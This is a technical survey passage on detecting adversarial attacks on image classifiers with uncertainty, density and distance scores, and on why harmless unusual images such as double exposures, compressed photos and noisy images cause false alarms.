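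Distance-based surprise is the ratio a/b, where a is the distance from the new image to the nearest training image with the same predicted class, and b is the distance from that training image to its nearest neighbour in any other class. If a = 2 and b = 8, the surprise is 0.25.

A pixel interpolation or an attack that lands far from the training images should have a large a and therefore a high surprise. The surprise of a latent interpolation is harder to predict. If the training data include similar digits, a may be only 1, but those digits lie near the border between classes, so b may be only 2. The surprise is then 0.5, higher than in the first example even though the image is closer to the training data. Kim and colleagues intended this, because they count images near a class boundary as surprising.

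They also trained attack detectors on their surprise scores and reported AUCs of up to 1.00 on MNIST and 0.945 on CIFAR-10. But the harmless images were all unaltered test images, so the results don't show whether the detectors would classify a double exposure, or even a noisy digit, as harmless.

An autoencoder can provide a score without using the classifier at all. The detector encodes the image, decodes the result and measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original:

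R(x) = ‖x − decode(encode(x))‖²

If the autoencoder has learned the data manifold well, it should reproduce realistic images accurately and others poorly. A latent interpolation should have a low reconstruction error because a decoder produced it, while a pixel interpolation should have a high one because the decoder has not learned to produce two overlapping digits.

An attack should also raise the error, but the increase should depend on how much the attack changes the pixels, not on how much it changes the classifier's answer. A barely visible attack may therefore have a much lower error than an obvious but harmless double exposure.

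### Feature collapse

Detectors that rely on features work only if unusual images have unusual features, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. A classifier only has to keep the information that separates its classes. If a digit classifier identified 0s by a single large loop, a handbag with a round handle might have nearly the same features as a 0. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) discusses this problem, called feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar images onto the features of familiar ones, so no distance measure that uses those features can separate them.

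One remedy is to make distances between features reflect distances between images. Mukhoti and colleagues express this as a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which for any two images x₁ and x₂ requires

L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ U · d(x₁, x₂)

Here d is a distance, and L and U are positive constants. The lower bound prevents collapse by keeping different images apart. The upper bound stops a small change in the image from causing a large change in the features.

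Mukhoti and colleagues encourage both properties by combining residual connections with spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, giving x + g(x), and spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch distances. If g stretches them by a factor of at most 0.5, the whole block multiplies every distance by between 0.5 and 1.5, so it can't map two different inputs to the same point. But for their main test on digits, they set the limit for each layer at 3, which is too loose for this guarantee, so the evidence that their features don't collapse is experimental. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds both the lower and upper bounds on how much distances change into the design of the network.

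The constraint could increase false alarms on double exposures. Suppose L = 0.5 and U = 2. An attack that changes a training image by 1 unit moves its features by at most 2. If a double exposure differs from every training image by at least 6 units, its features are at least 3 away from those of any training image. By ordinary distance in feature space, the double exposure is therefore farther from its nearest training image than the attack is. A score such as Mahalanobis distance could still reverse this order because it gives more weight to some directions.

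### Ambiguous images that look far from everything

A method called Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) has almost the opposite problem to feature collapse, because it can treat a familiar but ambiguous image as unfamiliar. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) introduced DUQ, which replaces the softmax layer with one centre e_c for each class. It scores how well an image fits class c with

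K_c = exp(−D_c² / (2σ²))

Here D_c² is the average squared difference between the class's centre and the image's features, once the features have been multiplied by a class-specific weight matrix. The network chooses the class with the highest K_c. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) defines the uncertainty as 1 minus that highest value.

*probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, sets σ to 0.1. Ignoring the class-specific matrices, suppose the centres for 1 and 7 are 0.6 apart.

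| Input | Distance to nearest centre | Highest K_c | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 1 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Digit halfway between 1 and 7 | 0.30 | 0.011 | 0.989 |
| Shoe | 0.80 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |

The halfway digit is a fairly good example of two classes, but DUQ gives it almost the same uncertainty as the shoe. Mukhoti and colleagues make this objection and conclude that DUQ can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. In this example, a threshold just above 0.989 would separate the two images, but another unfamiliar image could easily lie 0.30 from one of the centres. DUQ is therefore likely to flag both kinds of interpolation, but an attack that lands near the wrong centre would have low uncertainty.

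DUQ can also be hard to train. Mukhoti and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) describes similar trouble with a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Spectral normalisation helped when it replaced the gradient penalty that DUQ uses to encourage the bi-Lipschitz property.

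### Density and entropy together

Mukhoti and colleagues' own method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), uses separate scores for unfamiliarity and ambiguity. After training an ordinary softmax classifier with the regularised features described above, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. Unlike Lee and colleagues' method, it gives each class its own covariance matrix Σ_c. The density of a new image with features z is

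q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

where π_c is the share of training images in class c and N is the Gaussian density. DDU then sorts images with two thresholds:

- If the density is low, the image is unfamiliar and the classifier's probabilities are not reliable.
- If the density is high and the softmax entropy is also high, the image is familiar but ambiguous.
- If the density is high and the entropy is low, the image is ordinary.

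Mukhoti and colleagues keep the softmax layer because the Gaussians that best describe feature density don't necessarily give the best class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, using the Gaussians for class probabilities as well as density raised the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from about 2.2% to 4.1%.

Under these rules, a latent interpolation should count as ambiguous if the training data include similar images. A pixel interpolation and an adversarial example off the data manifold should both count as unfamiliar, and DDU has no further rule to tell them apart.

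To test the method, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, which contains equal numbers of ordinary MNIST digits and generated ambiguous ones. They trained three networks on it and measured how well each score separated Dirty-MNIST test images from pictures of clothing in Fashion-MNIST.

| Network | AUC of softmax entropy | AUC of feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a small early convolutional network | 0.842 | 0.714 |
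| VGG-16, a deeper network without residual connections | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation (DDU) | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Entropy did about equally well on all three networks, and it erred largely because ambiguous digits and images of clothing had similar scores. Density was almost perfect on the regularised network but worse than entropy on LeNet, which fits the feature-collapse explanation.

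The networks also differ in other ways, so this test doesn't show which design choice mattered. Mukhoti and colleagues ran a further experiment on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. Adding spectral normalisation to a large residual network raised the AUC of density from 0.961 to 0.979, while VGG-16 reached only about 0.89 with or without it. They suggest the residual connections may matter more than spectral normalisation.

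Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, repeated the Dirty-MNIST test with a small convolutional network and found a much smaller advantage for DDU. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.985, compared with 0.981 for ordinary softmax confidence and 0.947 for dropout. This measure also depends on the proportions of the two groups, so these scores can't be compared directly with the AUCs above. They still suggest that DDU's large advantage over softmax scores depends on the network and the training.

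Neither test included attacks or pixel interpolations, and clothing is an easy outlier to detect among digits.

### Sixteen detectors on four kinds of input

Weiss and colleagues tested 16 detectors on attacks and several other kinds of unusual image, using MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They used four network designs and trained each network five times. Eleven detectors used output probabilities from a single network, dropout or an ensemble of 20 networks. Four used surprise scores or an autoencoder. The last, Dissector, checks whether the network's intermediate layers support its final answer.

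Each detector had to separate ordinary test images from four other groups:

- Ambiguous images came from AmbiGuess, their generator of images between two classes.
- Adversarial images came from four standard attacks.
- Corrupted images had changes, such as blurring, that leave the correct label the same.
- Invalid images came from the other dataset, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier.

The table gives average AUCs for seven of the detectors, with MNIST before the slash and Fashion-MNIST after it.

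| Detector | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Mutual information, dropout | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.61 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.86 |
| Mutual information, ensemble | 0.84 / 0.57 | Not tested | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.86 |
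| Distance-based surprise | 0.48 / 0.31 | 0.93 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis surprise | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Autoencoder error | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

Most of the distance measures detected attacks much better than the measures based on output probabilities did, and they didn't flag ambiguous images. But they flagged corrupted images nearly as readily as attacks. For Mahalanobis surprise on Fashion-MNIST, the AUC was 0.83 for corrupted images and 0.86 for attacks. The AUCs for invalid images were higher still, but a user may well want those flagged, since no label applies to them.

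Ideally, ambiguity would not affect mutual information, but on both datasets, mutual information from dropout separated ambiguous images from ordinary ones better than it separated attacks from ordinary ones. The ensemble's mutual information came closer to the ideal on Fashion-MNIST, with an AUC of 0.57 for ambiguous images, but not on MNIST.

Some surprise scores had AUCs far below 0.5 on ambiguous images, meaning these images usually scored as more typical than real test images. This may be because AmbiGuess also generated the ambiguous training images, and the images its decoders produce may vary less than real images of handwriting or clothing. Distance-based surprise was closer to chance on MNIST, perhaps because its ratio rises near a class boundary.

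The autoencoder trained on digits separated clothing from digits almost perfectly, but the one trained on clothing did no better than chance at flagging digits. Weiss and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder trained on complex images also learns to reproduce simpler ones. An autoencoder trained on varied photographs might reproduce a double exposure well and fail to flag it.

### Comparing attacks with harmless images

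Weiss and colleagues compared each unusual group with ordinary images but did not compare the groups with one another. A rough estimate is possible if the scores of every group follow a bell curve with the same spread. Let A be the AUC for attacks against ordinary images, and B the AUC for another unusual group against ordinary images. The AUC for attacks against that group is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) − Φ⁻¹(B))

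where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For Mahalanobis surprise on attacked and corrupted digits, this gives Φ(1.55 − 1.13), or about 0.67. The table applies the same formula to three of the MNIST detectors.

| Detector | Attacks against ambiguous images | Attacks against corrupted images | Attacks against invalid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
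| Mutual information, dropout | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Mahalanobis surprise | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

Real scores are often skewed, so these estimates are rough. They suggest that Mahalanobis surprise separates attacks from familiar ambiguous images very well, but separates attacks from corrupted digits much less well than its 0.94 on attacks against ordinary digits would imply. Weiss and colleagues recommend using several detectors together. Adding softmax entropy would help to identify ambiguous images, but by these estimates it barely separates attacks from corrupted digits.

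The favourable result on ambiguity depends on the training data. Weiss and colleagues trained the classifiers on ambiguous images as well as ordinary ones, so that the ambiguous test images would not also be unfamiliar. Most classifiers are not trained on ambiguous images, and their distance scores for such images could be much higher, as in the invented example where the squared Mahalanobis distance rose from 4 to 64.

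The Fashion-MNIST result suggests that a detector can also learn to treat blended images as normal. Most of the ambiguous Fashion-MNIST images look like double exposures, yet Mahalanobis surprise had an AUC of only 0.32 on them. The Mahalanobis score apparently depends on whether the training data include similar images, even if such images would never occur naturally.

The tests also leave out some important cases. The attacks targeted single networks, so Weiss and colleagues did not test the ensembles on them. They note that stronger attacks could defeat softmax-based detectors. They did not try attacks aimed at the distance measures, which they think might be possible too, though much harder. Their appendix gives identical average AUCs for all four network designs, so it does not show how the results vary between them.

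### Larger networks and colour photographs

MNIST and Fashion-MNIST contain only small grey images, and results on colour photographs are less complete. Mukhoti and colleagues tested DDU on ImageNet classifiers, using photographs of objects outside the classifiers' categories as the unfamiliar images. Density had an AUC of 0.594 with a standard 50-layer residual network and 0.632 with a wider one. Both scores were better than those of softmax entropy, which were close to chance, but far below the 0.999 on Dirty-MNIST.

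They also found that DDU detected corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs better than other methods that use a single pass through one network. They count this as a success because corruption can make a classifier unreliable. In an attack detector, the same sensitivity to corruption means more false alarms on photographs that are merely blurred or noisy.

The severity of the corruption also matters. Yoon and Kim compare several methods on CIFAR-10 photographs with five levels of corruption, using figures from earlier work for every method except their own. For a method that uses feature density in its predictions, the area under the precision–recall curve rose from 0.579 at the mildest level to 0.777 at the most severe. For ordinary softmax confidence, it rose from 0.564 to 0.750. Both methods therefore separated mildly corrupted photographs from clean ones only slightly, but did much better when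 the corruption was severe. The comparison did not include attacks, so it doesn't show how severe the corruption must be for a photograph to become as suspicious as an attacked one.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, cites evidence that the reliability of single-pass distance and density methods depends on the network's architecture and training. The high AUCs on digits may therefore not hold for a large photograph classifier, and a threshold chosen for one network may not suit another.

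## False alarms in adversarial detection

A threshold chosen on one set of harmless images may not suit another set either. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, so it depends on which harmless inputs the tester collects. If a share w of them are unusual and the rest are ordinary, then

false-positive rate = (1 − w) × (rate on ordinary images) + w × (rate on unusual images)

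Suppose a detector flags 1% of ordinary photographs and 60% of double exposures. Its false-positive rate is 1% in a test without double exposures, 6.9% if they make up a tenth of the harmless images, and 30.5% if they make up half. The AUC is also an average weighted by the mix of harmless images. If it is 0.95 when they are all ordinary photographs and 0.45 when they are all double exposures, it is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 in the three tests.

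### Noisy images as the negative class

Feinman and colleagues matched the noisy images in their negative class to each attack. For attacks that alter every pixel slightly, the noise had the same average size as the attack's changes. For two attacks that push a limited number of pixels to their extreme values, the researchers changed the same number of pixels at random. They altered only images that the network had classified correctly, because an attacker has no reason to alter the others. The noisy images therefore came from pictures the network found relatively easy, and noisy versions of harder pictures might have caused more false alarms.

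"Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts" tested softmax variance and feature density separately, and also combined the two scores with logistic regression. The combined detector had an AUC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.902 on photographs of house numbers and 0.855 on CIFAR-10. The paper's headline range of 85% to 93% comes from these combined scores, not from uncertainty alone. The logistic regression was also trained on examples of the same attacks used in the test.

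Uncertainty alone did worst against the prolonged iterative attack on CIFAR-10. Only 3.6% of the attacked images had a higher variance than their noisy copies, and only 4.0% had a higher variance than their unaltered originals. A variance threshold low enough to catch most of these attacks would probably flag most harmless images as well.

One of the combined detector's two scores ranked the images almost backwards against this attack, but the detector still had an AUC of 0.954, evidently because the attacked images had unusually low feature density. Someone who saw only the combined AUC wouldn't know that one score had failed.

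Noise of the same size as an attack is also a fairly mild test of harmless variation. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, this attack moved a CIFAR-10 image by an average distance of 2.14. Suppose two photographs differ by 0.3 in a typical colour value. A double exposure that blends them equally then differs from each by about 0.15 per value. Across the image's 3,072 colour values, that is a distance of 0.15 × √3,072 ≈ 8.3, about four times as far as the attack. Distance alone doesn't determine the uncertainty score, but a low false-positive rate on small amounts of noise is weak evidence that the rate will also be low on double exposures.

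### The cats-and-dogs test

Smith and Gal used larger and more realistic pictures. They took a ResNet already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer, and trained it to tell cats from dogs. Only the new part of the network varied between the 20 dropout passes, so all 20 predictions used the same features.

The tests measured how well each score separated ordinary and noisy photographs from images made by three attacks: the fast gradient method, which takes a single step; the basic iterative method, which takes many small steps; and a version of the iterative method with momentum. The attack size in the table is the largest change allowed to any pixel value.

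| Attack | Size | Labels changed | AUC of predictive entropy | AUC of mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 5 | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Basic iterative | 10 | 92% | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Momentum iterative | 5 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Momentum iterative | 10 | 91% | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Fast gradient | 5 | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Fast gradient | 10 | 55% | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Mutual information was the only score that did better than chance on all three attacks, but even its best AUC, 0.73, would mean many false alarms. If we again assume bell-shaped scores, a threshold that caught 90% of attacks would also flag about two thirds of the harmless images. Under the same assumption, a threshold that flagged only 5% of harmless images would catch about 22% of attacks.

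The fast gradient attack changed the label in only about half the cases. When Smith and Gal left out the failed attempts, the AUC of mutual information was about 0.50 and 0.49 at the two sizes, no better than chance. They suspected that the attack's low success rate was related to the difficulty of detecting it, but did not investigate further.

All these false alarms occurred with no interpolations in the negative class. Adding pixel interpolations would probably have lowered the AUC of mutual information, because mutual information peaked on such images in the experiments with digits. For example, if pixel interpolations made up a third of the negative class and mutual information separated attacks from them no better than chance, its AUC against the basic iterative attack would fall from 0.73 to about 0.65. Adding latent interpolations might have had little effect on the AUC or even raised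 it.

### Compressed photographs of real faces

A detector can also raise false alarms on images much more common than double exposures, such as heavily compressed JPEG files. JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and discards fine detail within each one. At low quality settings, the edges of the blocks become visible.

In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) describe their entry in a competition to create and identify deepfakes (realistic fake pictures of people). They generated 1,002 faces and added small adversarial changes so that deepfake classifiers would accept them as real. They then tried to build a detector for such changes.

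In their first attempt, they cropped each picture in three ways and measured how much each crop changed the outputs of eight deepfake classifiers. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on the resulting 24 numbers. It separated attacked fakes from unattacked ones with an AUC of 0.981 and flagged fewer than 0.5% of the unattacked fakes.

Kim and colleagues then ran the detector on the competition's test images. The organisers had not said how much each image had been compressed, so the team estimated the JPEG quality from the visible blocks. The table shows how often the detector falsely reported an attack.

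| Estimated JPEG quality | Images | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50 to 59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60 to 69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70 to 79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80 to 89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 90 or above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

The false alarm rate was about 27% across all 6,002 images in the table. Testing only high-quality files would have given a rate of 6.7%, and testing only the worst files would have given 87.2%. Even 6.7% is more than ten times the rate on the unattacked fakes in the first test.

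Heavily compressed images might also differ from the others in subject or source. To check whether compression itself was responsible, Kim and colleagues altered 20 real pictures and compared the resulting changes in the classifiers' outputs with those typical of attacks. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, JPEG compression scored between 0.92 and 0.96, light noise scored 0.89, and stronger noise and blurring scored below 0.70. The sample is small, but it suggests that compression was the main cause. The attack may have made the resemblance closer, because Kim and colleagues designed its changes to survive JPEG compression.

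This detector measured how unstable the classifiers' outputs were and did not use entropy or mutual information, so its error rates can't be assumed to apply to those scores. Kim and colleagues also tried Mahalanobis distance, which performed even worse. When they compared attacked images with pictures of real faces compressed at two quality levels, the AUCs were 0.02 and 0.18 with one deepfake classifier, and 0.01 and 0.07 with another. The compressed pictures nearly always scored as farther from the training data than the attacked images did. At the lower quality level, a threshold that caught most attacks would have flagged almost every compressed picture.

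Another version combined distances from five layers of a network and had a perfect AUC in a trial with 100 images of each kind. After its feature statistics were refitted for the full test set, it caught none of the 1,002 attacked images. The distances were almost seven times larger on average, so the boundary learned in the small trial no longer worked.

### Noise, pixelation and mild shifts

Some recent tests still use clean images as the only negatives. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts a detector built for one classifier to work with another, and reports an average AUC of 0.877 for separating attacked images from clean ones. This can't be compared directly with the AUCs of Feinman and colleagues, because their negatives also included noisy images. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on how clean and attacked images behave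 in two different representations. But it considers only those two categories, and a double exposure doesn't fit naturally into either.

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) tests several kinds of harmless change. Its detector reconstructs the features of a network's earlier layers from those of its last layer, and measures how much the prediction changes when the image is slightly transformed. Poor reconstruction or an unstable prediction raises the suspicion score.

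The detector's threshold is set by scoring n harmless images, sorting the scores from lowest to highest, and taking the one in position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. The false-positive rate is then provably at most 5% on average, provided that future harmless images come from the same source as those n images. With a threshold set on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, the detector flagged 5.58% of another 5,000, which is close to the target given the sample size.

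The guarantee doesn't apply when the images change. Yun and colleagues kept the same threshold and altered the harmless photographs in five ways:

| Change to the photographs | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% |
| Contrast | 4.68% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.46% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.00% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% |

The detector handled the first three changes well, so it doesn't respond to every departure from the training data. Setting a new threshold using images with the same kind of change brought every false alarm rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. But this requires knowing in advance which changes will occur, and a higher threshold would presumably let more attacks through.

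In a separate experiment, Yun and colleagues varied the amount of random noise and kept only the noisy images whose predicted class did not change.

| Size of the noise | Rate at a threshold set for 1% | Rate at a threshold set for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.93% | 4.77% |
| 8/255 | 1.05% | 4.46% |
| 32/255 | 12.38% | 17.51% |

Many of their attacks had a maximum size of 8/255, and noise of that size caused no extra false alarms. A test that used only noise matched to the attack, like the one Feinman and colleagues ran, would therefore have found no problem. Tightening the threshold from 5% to 1% removed four fifths of the false alarms on clean images, but less than a third of those on images with the larger noise.

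A detector can flag harmless changes, such as mirroring, if its threshold was set without examples of them. In another analysis, Yun and colleagues used a related score that compares each altered image with its original, which a detector in use would not have. They set the threshold to flag 5% of images with one kind of harmless change at a time, and averaged the results over 12 combinations of dataset and network. A threshold set on noisy images flagged 54% of mirror images and 66% of cropped ones. One set on cropped images flagged 27% of mirror images and 22% of noisy ones. When they set the threshold on all three kinds together, the rates were between 4.3% and 5.6%.

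Zhou and colleagues report a more encouraging result for USAD, a detector based partly on uncertainty. They tested it on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs designed to resemble the original CIFAR-10 test set. Both of USAD's measures flagged fewer than 10% of the harmless batches while detecting every attacked batch. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of the harmless batches, the two measures still detected 99.57% and 99.93% of the attacked ones.

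This shows that a detector can tolerate a mild shift without missing strong attacks. But the test is easier than judging single images because USAD pools evidence from 50 images at a time. CIFAR-10.1 also consists of normal photographs, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a batch of double exposures or badly compressed files.

### How rare attacks multiply false alarms

Even a detector with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are attacks and 10,000 are harmless but off-manifold. Its detector catches 90% of the attacks, but also flags 0.1% of ordinary images and 80% of the harmless off-manifold ones.

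| Kind of image | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Harmless, off-manifold | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 |
| Ordinary | 989,900 | 0.1% | 990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 9,080 |

Only 90 of the 9,080 alarms, or about 1%, are real attacks. Off-manifold images cause 88% of the alarms, although they make up only 1% of all images. A tester who had used only ordinary images as negatives would have expected 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless images, or about 1,000, to raise false alarms. With the 90 real attacks, the tester would have predicted that about 8% of alarms were real.

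Reducing false alarms on ordinary images would barely help. Even if the detector never flagged an ordinary image, only 90 of the remaining 8,090 alarms, or 1.1%, would be attacks. Cutting the false-alarm rate on off-manifold images from 80% to 10% instead would raise that share to 4.3%.

The overall AUC would barely reflect this problem. If the scores of all three groups follow bell curves of equal spread, the rates in the example correspond to an AUC of 0.999 against ordinary images and about 0.62 against off-manifold ones. In a test that mixed ordinary and off-manifold images in their natural proportions, the overall AUC would be 0.995. The tester therefore has to report the false-positive rate for off-manifold images separately, as well as including them in the negative class. Weiss and colleagues reported separate AUCs in this way when they compared sixteen detectors.

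The result also depends on how common attacks are. If 10,000 of the million images were attacks, with the same number of harmless off-manifold images, about half the alarms would be real. A service under sustained attack could therefore find the same detector useful.

Yun and colleagues measured how adding a detector changed their classifier's results. Without the detector, the classifier correctly labelled 92.49% of clean images and 25.75% of images from a one-step attack. With the detector, they counted a clean image as a success only if the classifier labelled it correctly and the detector let it pass. They counted an attack image as a success if the detector flagged it or the classifier labelled it correctly. At a threshold set for 1% false positives, the success rates were 91.77% on clean images and 71.43% on attack images.

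The detector lost 0.72 percentage points on clean images and gained 45.68 on attacks, so it improved overall accuracy only if attacks made up more than about 1.6% of the inputs. At the 5% threshold, the break-even point was about 5.7%. These figures assume that a missed attack and a needless refusal are equally bad. If a missed attack is much worse, the detector may be worthwhile at far lower attack rates. The figures also assume that all harmless images are clean, so unusual harmless images would raise the break-even point.

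### Declining a prediction or alleging an attack

Whether flagging a double exposure as adversarial counts as a mistake depends on what the system does next. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a review of detection methods, describes detectors as rejecting an adversarial input before it reaches the classifier. After rejecting an input, the system might only withhold an answer, or it might go on to block the sender.

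If a system's only job is to withhold unreliable predictions, it may be right to flag both the attack and the double exposure, since neither gives a good basis for a single label. In Gal and Ghahramani's post office example, a person would read the doubtful zip code, and it wouldn't matter much whether the cause was an attacker, a smudge or two overlapping digits. Much of the research on uncertainty is meant for this use, where a score that responds to every kind of unusual image is an advantage.

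A system that declines too often still loses useful answers. In the experiments of Feinman and colleagues, noise reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 82.6% to 79.2%, so if a system had refused all the noisy images, most of the lost answers would have been correct. Accuracy on house numbers fell further, from 92.2% to 79.2%, which makes caution easier to justify. A detector used for this purpose should be judged by whether it flags the images that the classifier gets wrong.

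Blocking a user or reporting an attack requires evidence of who altered an image and why, but an uncertainty score describes only how a model responds to the image. In the hypothetical example, a service that suspended the sender of every flagged image would act on 8,990 harmless images to stop 90 attacks. Many of the senders might only have uploaded a badly compressed photograph. Some groups of users could also be wrongly suspended more often than others, for example if their phones or connections produced lower-quality files.

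Human review lies between these two uses. A reviewer in the example would have to look at about 100 images for each real attack, instead of the 12 expected from a test on ordinary images. Reviewers can easily dismiss a double exposure, but they may struggle to recognise an attack because its changes are often invisible.

The assumed 90% detection rate may also be too optimistic, because attacks designed with a detector in mind often evade it. An earlier study cited by Aldahdooh and colleagues broke all ten detectors it tested. People who send harmless images have no reason to avoid the alarm, so as attackers adapt, real attacks could make up an even smaller share of the alarms, unless the detector can tell the two kinds of image apart.

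## Methods for telling benign unusual images from attacks

Several methods might reduce these false alarms, although researchers developed most of them for other purposes. Some combine a score for ambiguity with a score for distance from the training data. Others train the classifier on interpolated images to make such images familiar. Still others check how the prediction changes when the image is projected or rounded.

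### Sorting uncertain images by cause

Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, start with images that an uncertainty measure has already flagged and sort them by the likely reason. Their method measures how similar two images' features are in the same way as kernel density does, and computes three scores for each image:

- The out-of-distribution score is 1 divided by the image's average similarity to the training images. An image is out-of-distribution if its average similarity is lower than that of every training image.
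- The boundary score measures similarity to validation images that the classifier labelled correctly, but as a different class from the new image.
- The misclassification score measures similarity to validation images that the classifier wrongly put in the same class as the new image.

Suppose the classifier labels a new digit "7". The digit's average similarity is 0.30 to the 1s that the classifier recognised and 0.02 to the 1s that it mistook for 7s. If the other classes contribute nothing, the boundary score is 0.30 and the misclassification score is 0.02, which suggests that the digit lies between a 1 and a 7. An image can exceed the thresholds for both scores, and one that exceeds none of the three thresholds goes into a category called "other".

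Sun and colleagues tested the method on Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary and ambiguous digits, with Fashion-MNIST clothing as the out-of-distribution images. They also built a similar dataset from CIFAR-10, with handwritten digits as the out-of-distribution images. In the table, precision is the share of images the method assigned to a category that belong there, and recall is the share of images belonging to a category that the method assigned to it.

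| Category | Precision, digits | Recall, digits | Precision, CIFAR-10 | Recall, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.959 |
| Boundary | 0.959 | 0.963 | 0.813 | 0.975 |
| Misclassification | 0.918 | 0.932 | 0.688 | 0.724 |

These results are good, but parts of the test were easy. An ordinary autoencoder also found all the clothing among the digits. The misclassification test on digits used equal numbers of correctly classified and misclassified images. If only 5% of images were misclassified, the same error rates would give a precision of about 37% instead of 92%. Sun and colleagues also counted every generated digit as a boundary image, although more than a third of them have unambiguous labels. The boundary score may therefore partly reflect how generated digits differ from real ones.

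The ambiguous images in the test were latent interpolations, so the test shows that the method can separate such images from images of clothing. It included no pixel interpolations or attacks. The method would probably classify a double exposure as out-of-distribution, along with any attack whose features resemble no class. An attack that stopped as soon as the label changed might fall into the boundary category instead.

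An attack that produces a confident prediction might never reach the sorting stage, because the uncertainty measure has to flag it first. When Sun and colleagues examined the 5% of images on which a deep ensemble was most uncertain, almost all were out-of-distribution. But with Monte Carlo dropout, some out-of-distribution images were among the most certain. They suggest that extreme inputs can saturate the network, so that its output stays the same whichever units dropout switches off.

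### Four combinations of ambiguity and distance

DDU measures feature density for every image and uses softmax entropy to identify ambiguity, so it doesn't depend on a first flag. One threshold for each score gives four combinations, and the table shows where harmless images and attacks are likely to fall.

| Entropy | Distance from training data | Harmless images | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A clear 7 | A 1 whose altered features are typical of a 7 |
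| High | Low | A digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 | An on-manifold attack that stops near the class boundary |
| Low | High | A double exposure that the network confidently calls a 7 | An off-manifold attack that makes the network confident |
| High | High | A double exposure that divides the network's probability between two digits | An off-manifold attack that stops as the label changes |

Adding the second score lets a detector flag only images far from the training data, so it can accept the ambiguous digit despite its high entropy. But both rows with a high distance contain harmless images as well as attacks.

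Entropy could separate a double exposure from a strong off-manifold attack only if the blend left the network undecided, since a strong attack makes it confident. Smith and Gal found high entropy for images between digits, but Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, found the opposite for photographs. They blended 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes, pixel by pixel, in 20 proportions, and an ordinary network's predictions had low entropy at every proportion. For a network like this, both kinds of image would combine low entropy with a high distance.

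A detector could instead measure how far an image is from real photographs and treat very distant images as harmless, since many double exposures differ from any real photograph much more than a barely visible attack does. But an attacker could then avoid detection by making a larger change, as long as nobody looked closely at the picture.

### Making double exposures familiar

Mixup changes what the classifier finds unusual. It trains the network on pixel interpolations of random pairs of training images, and mixes their labels in the same proportion. If λ is the share of the first image in the blend, and y1 and y2 are the labels of the two images, the blend's label is

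y = λ·y1 + (1 − λ)·y2

For example, a training image that blends 70% of a 3 with 30% of a 7 has a label of 0.7 for "3" and 0.3 for "7", so the network learns to divide its probability between the two digits.

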